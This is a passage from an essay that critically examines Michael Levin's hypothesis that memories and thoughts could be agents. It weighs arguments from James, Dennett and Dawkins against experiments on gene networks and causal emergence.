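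The moths would have to succeed on their first attempt, before they could learn about nectar by trial and error. The researchers would also need a group that had smelled the same odours without the rewards, to check that the moths were not just drawn to familiar smells.

Even a clear success would not show whether the moths had improvised or relied on a fixed conversion that evolution had built. A stronger test would use a body that evolution could not have prepared the animal for, such as that of a two-headed planarian. Researchers could teach ordinary worms a route to food, cut them, make the pieces regrow with two heads, and see whether the new worms can use the lesson with heads that pull in opposite directions. Forde's mixed results suggest that the first difficulty would be getting ordinary worms to learn the route.

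## Can a memory be an agent?

Levin suggests that if animals do remap their memories, the memories may help the animal do it. He hypothesizes that some information structures "actively facilitate" their own transformation for new settings, and that evolution has given them minimal agency.

The idea that memories are agents extends Levin's continuum of agency from physical systems to the patterns within them. Many patterns can occupy the same brain, and none of them has its own body. If patterns also belong on the continuum, a single brain may contain many agents besides the person.

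### Passive data, active data and agency

Levin starts from ordinary computers, which treat data as passive. The user wants a file to mean one thing, and the computer is supposed to preserve both the file and that meaning. He then mentions a view that algorithms are what persists. An algorithm is information too, but running it changes what happens next. Levin wants to go further, to information with some slight agency, and he doubts that any principled line separates data from algorithms or memories from minds.

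Malicious software illustrates these steps. A computer virus is a string of symbols that is passive on a disk but copies itself when a machine runs it. Some malicious programs also check whether a copy has reached another machine, and try a different route if it hasn't. Such a program is a pattern with no body of its own, but it can reach the same result in more than one way.

So the general idea isn't absurd, and it doesn't depend on living material. Levin writes that only living beings are currently clearly recognised as interpreting what they sense to any great extent, but that engineers could probably build this ability into many other kinds of mind. He has to show that a memory is more like the program that changes its route than like the phone number.

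### From fleeting thoughts to whole personalities

For minds, Levin proposes a series that begins with fleeting thoughts and moves on to persistent or intrusive ones, such as a recurring worry. Tulpas come next. These are companions that some people deliberately imagine until they seem to speak and act by themselves. The separate identities of people with dissociative disorders follow, and the series ends with ordinary whole personalities, which can produce all the others. Levin's motto for this part of the article is the parting words of a hallucinated voice that had correctly diagnosed a patient's brain tumour: "We are pleased to have helped you. Goodbye."

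The upper end of the series is more convincing. A dissociated identity may have its own name and preferences, and a therapist can ask it questions and get answers. But it uses the patient's language and intelligence to answer. More of the person's brain takes part in the patterns further up the series, which may be the only reason they seem more like agents. If so, a fleeting thought need not have any agency.

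Levin takes the phrase "thoughts are thinkers" from the psychologist William James. In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), James argued that psychologists don't need a soul or ego behind the stream of consciousness to do the thinking. The passing thought is itself the thinker, and each thought takes over what the previous one owned. This is very close to Levin's Selflets, but James's passing thought is everything a person is conscious of at that moment, so there is only one thinker at a time, whereas Levin proposes many.

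### The argument from patterns

Levin admits that it "seems crazy" to call a temporary pattern in an excitable medium an agent. He replies that human beings are agents even though we too are such patterns, temporary but self-maintaining. Since he sees no sharp line between patterns like us and the patterns we call thoughts, he concludes that thoughts may have some agency as well.

Levin's account of human beings is largely sound. A person persists while the body replaces its molecules, much as a whirlpool keeps its shape while water runs through it. Unlike a whirlpool, a person also works to stay alive by finding food and avoiding danger.

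That difference is a problem for the argument. Whirlpools are patterns too, so being a pattern can't be what makes us agents. On Levin's own account from 2019, agency depends on a loop of measuring, comparing and correcting. To show that a memory is an agent, he would need to find such a loop in it, and the fact that we are patterns doesn't show that it has one. The lack of a sharp line doesn't show this either, since a continuum of agency can still include things that have none.

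Levin can at least use the argument to answer the objection that a memory can't be an agent because it is only a pattern. He can fairly reply that the person objecting is also only a pattern.

Levin's references include "Real Patterns", a 1991 essay by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, which helps to separate the question of whether a memory is a real pattern from the question of whether it is an agent. Dennett discusses the Game of Life, a grid of squares that turn on and off by a simple rule. One arrangement of five squares, the glider, reappears every four steps, one square further along the diagonal. You could work out the future of the grid by applying the rule to every square, but following the glider is far quicker. For Dennett, a pattern is real if it allows this kind of shortcut. Memories easily meet this test, because predicting what a trained rat will do is much simpler from what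 it has learned than from its molecules. The glider also meets the test, but it has no goals and usually breaks up when it runs into something.

By Dennett's related test for agency, we should credit a system with beliefs and desires if that lets us predict it better than we could otherwise. A memory is then an agent only if treating it this way helps us predict what it does. Dennett and Levin wrote an essay together in 2020 about treating cells and tissues as agents.

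### What a memory would want

Levin suggests that a memory would want to be used again. Memories might shape the mind that holds them, helping to build the niche in which that mind will use them later. Biologists use the term "niche construction" for cases such as beavers building dams that create the ponds they live in. Levin adds that memories might cooperate, or compete for opportunities.

A fear of dogs shows how this could work, though the example is not Levin's. A dog bites a boy, and the memory makes him cross the street whenever he sees another dog. He never meets a friendly one that might correct the fear, and each escape feels like proof that he was right to avoid the dog, which keeps the memory strong.

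Circles like this are real, and therapists spend a lot of time trying to break them, but they don't require goals. A riverbed, for example, guides the water that deepens it. Memories may also look purposeful because of a kind of selection. In 1976 the biologist Richard Dawkins coined the word *meme* for a piece of culture, such as a tune or a catchphrase, that spreads by imitation. Tunes that are easier to remember spread more widely, even though tunes have no goals. In the same way, the memories we keep using may just be the ones that happened to be easy to reuse.

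A meme and an agent should behave differently when something gets in the way. In *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, Pezzulo and Levin (2026) use a definition of intelligence that they attribute to James: "a fixed goal with variable means of achieving it". Suppose a therapist persuades the boy to stop crossing the street, and the boy then meets several friendly dogs but decides that they are only pretending. The fear has survived in a new way, which looks like variable means. But the boy used his own intelligence to make up the excuse, perhaps because he didn't want to be wrong, and an observer would find it very hard to tell whether the memory or the boy was the intelligent one.

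Levin's two claims are also in tension here, because the more the reader of a memory does, the less the memory itself has to do. When he argues that living things reinterpret their memories, he gives the reader the larger role. He compares an engram to a prompt, with much of the hard work left to encoding and decoding. His example from the body is a simple voltage state that can make cells build a complete eye. The voltage can't contain all the information needed for an eye, so the cells must supply the rest.

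Levin could answer that a memory and its reader shape each other over time. He thinks networks of nerve cells mainly learn to interpret traces stored inside cells, rather than storing memories themselves, so old traces may have helped train the reader that now interprets them. That is possible, but books also change their readers, and nobody concludes from this that books have goals.

The answer also depends on whether the memory is in use. Rugg and Renoult distinguish active memory representations, which keep a retrieved memory in a state where it can have an influence, from latent ones, which are stored but not in use. Levin's description of memories as patterns in an excitable medium fits the active kind. But if you haven't thought about a childhood holiday for years, your memory of it may exist only as an inactive physical trace. An active memory might therefore be an agent only for the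 few seconds in which you are remembering. A latent one seems not to be an agent at all by Levin's standard for observers, which excludes photographic film because it stores a record without analysing it in a way that guides action.

### Whether anyone could test it

In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Michael Levin*, Levin defends his talk of agency as a set of "operational claims". He says they should be judged by which tools work, like places on his axis of persuadability. Because people can be wrong about which tools work, this is a good defence, though a limited one.

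Researchers have run a test of this sort on gene regulatory networks, which are sets of genes whose products turn one another up or down. *AI-driven automated discovery tools reveal diverse behavioral competencies of biological networks* treats computer models of these networks as agents. The researchers used a curiosity-driven search program to explore which steady states each network could reach, then disturbed the network to see which of those states it still reached. If a network keeps arriving at the same state despite disturbances, it makes some sense to call that state its goal, as we do with a thermostat.

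It is much less clear what the goal state of a memory would be. If the memory resists change, Levin can say it is maintaining itself. If it changes, he can say it is adapting to be used again, and if it vanishes, he can say it lost to a competitor. Because the theory fits all of these outcomes, it doesn't predict any of them. To avoid this, someone would have to state beforehand what a particular memory tends to preserve, block the usual way of preserving it, and show that it recovers in another way that the rest of the brain doesn't account for.

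Levin proposes transferring nicotine addiction from human donors to rats using Anthrobots, which are tiny moving clusters of human cells, and seeing whether the rats then seek out nicotine. It would be astonishing if they did, and it would show that an addiction can move between species. But it wouldn't show that the addiction is an agent, since viruses also move between species and don't have goals.

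The idea could still be useful in medicine. Levin hopes that doctors will learn to recognise and control lasting states of the body, such as patterns of stress, by treating them as very simple thoughts in the body's collective mind. *AI-Guided Resetting of Memories in Gene Regulatory Network Models* describes cases where this might matter. A gene network can get used to a drug, which then stops working, or can stay in a disease state after the original problem has gone. The paper reports stimuli that erase such memories in computer models without changing the connections between genes. A drug treatment based on this would be very welcome, but it would simply delete the memory, and nobody would need to consider the memory's goals.

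### Memories that hold a self together

Levin also suggests that memories help to create the self that owns them, a hypothesis that does not require memories to be agents. When a rat learns to press a lever for food, skin cells in its paws touch the lever and cells in its gut get the food. No single cell has both experiences, so the memory that connects them belongs to the rat as a whole. Levin asks whether having such memories helps to make the rat a whole. If so, memory would be a kind of *cognitive glue*, his term for whatever binds parts into a larger system with goals and memories that no part has.

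The example is slightly oversimplified, because some nerve cells in the rat's brain receive signals about both the lever and the food. But the idea still makes sense in terms of behaviour. A rat that remembers the lever uses its paws to feed its gut, which makes cells that never touch depend more on each other.

In the 2024 article, Levin reported that his group was already testing the idea by training associations into gene networks and measuring whether the training made the networks more coherent. One measure researchers use for this is *causal emergence*. *Evolving reservoir computers reveal bidirectional coupling between predictive power and emergent dynamics* describes one version, in which a large-scale feature of a system is emergent if it is fully determined by the system's parts and predicts the system's future better than any subset of those parts does.

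Suppose a device resets two lamps every second. If the lamps match, it turns both on or both off at random. If they don't, it turns one on and the other off, picked at random. Knowing only that the left lamp is on tells you nothing about the next second, since all four combinations are equally likely. But if you know that the lamps match, you know that they will match again, which rules out two of the four combinations and gives you one bit of information. Matching is therefore a feature of the pair that predicts something neither lamp predicts alone.

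*AI-Guided Resetting of Memories* reports that training raises causal emergence in gene-network models, as expected from Levin's hypothesis. However, the gains remained after the researchers erased the memories. If memory holds the network together, erasing it should have reversed at least some of the gains. Perhaps the network needs the memory only while the gains are forming. Or perhaps the memory didn't matter, and training changed the network in some other way.

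It is also doubtful that more causal emergence means more of a self. The two lamps have causal emergence, but they are not a self in any interesting sense. *Consilience in Causation*, which measures causal emergence differently, found instances of it with every measure of causation it assessed, especially where the small-scale workings were noisy. In the reservoir-computer study, which used simulated networks to forecast changes in an environment, causal emergence and success at forecasting each affected the other. A trained gene network might therefore score higher simply because its present state now gives more information about what comes next.

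### Later versions of the idea

Levin went further in August 2024, suggesting in *Patterns are alive, and we are living patterns* that patterns in a medium might be intelligent and that any distinction between thinkers and thoughts depends on the observer. In *Patterns can’t explain life’s complexity*, Perry Marshall disputed both that patterns are alive and that all life and thought consist of living patterns.

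In *Thoughts and thinkers*, Fields and Levin (2025) base the idea on information theory, which they say makes "objects" and "processes" interchangeable at every scale. We usually think of a thinker as an object and a thought as a process, but on this view each can be described as either. A commentary, *Balancing objects and processes* (2025), praises the attempt to end the old division between objects and processes but raises practical reservations and argues for pluralism in biology.

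This makes the claim about memories easier to accept, but it also takes away much of its content. If we can describe anything as a thinker, being able to describe a memory that way is not a discovery, and the description is justified only if it is useful. This view is also hard to reconcile with Levin's insistence in 2024 that selves are real and suffer, because whether a patient is in pain doesn't depend on who is looking.

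His latest work on machines relies much less on active memories. Pezzulo and Levin list five principles that engineers could borrow from living things. One is the continuous reconstruction of capabilities, which is close to Levin's claim that organisms keep reinterpreting what they have stored. Another is autonomy at several scales, so that a machine's parts would have some independence of their own. An engineer could apply both without supposing that any memory is an agent. (Levin's laboratory receives research funding from Astonishing Labs, a company that hopes to work on AI inspired by biology.)

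Levin has also begun to talk about patterns that exist apart from any body. In *A Cure For Mind-Blindness*, hbarjournal quotes him as saying that we could use living things as a "periscope" to map the Platonic realm. Plato held that forms such as the perfect circle exist independently of physical things. But patterns of this kind would make very odd memories, because a memory begins with something that happened to somebody, and the perfect circle does not.
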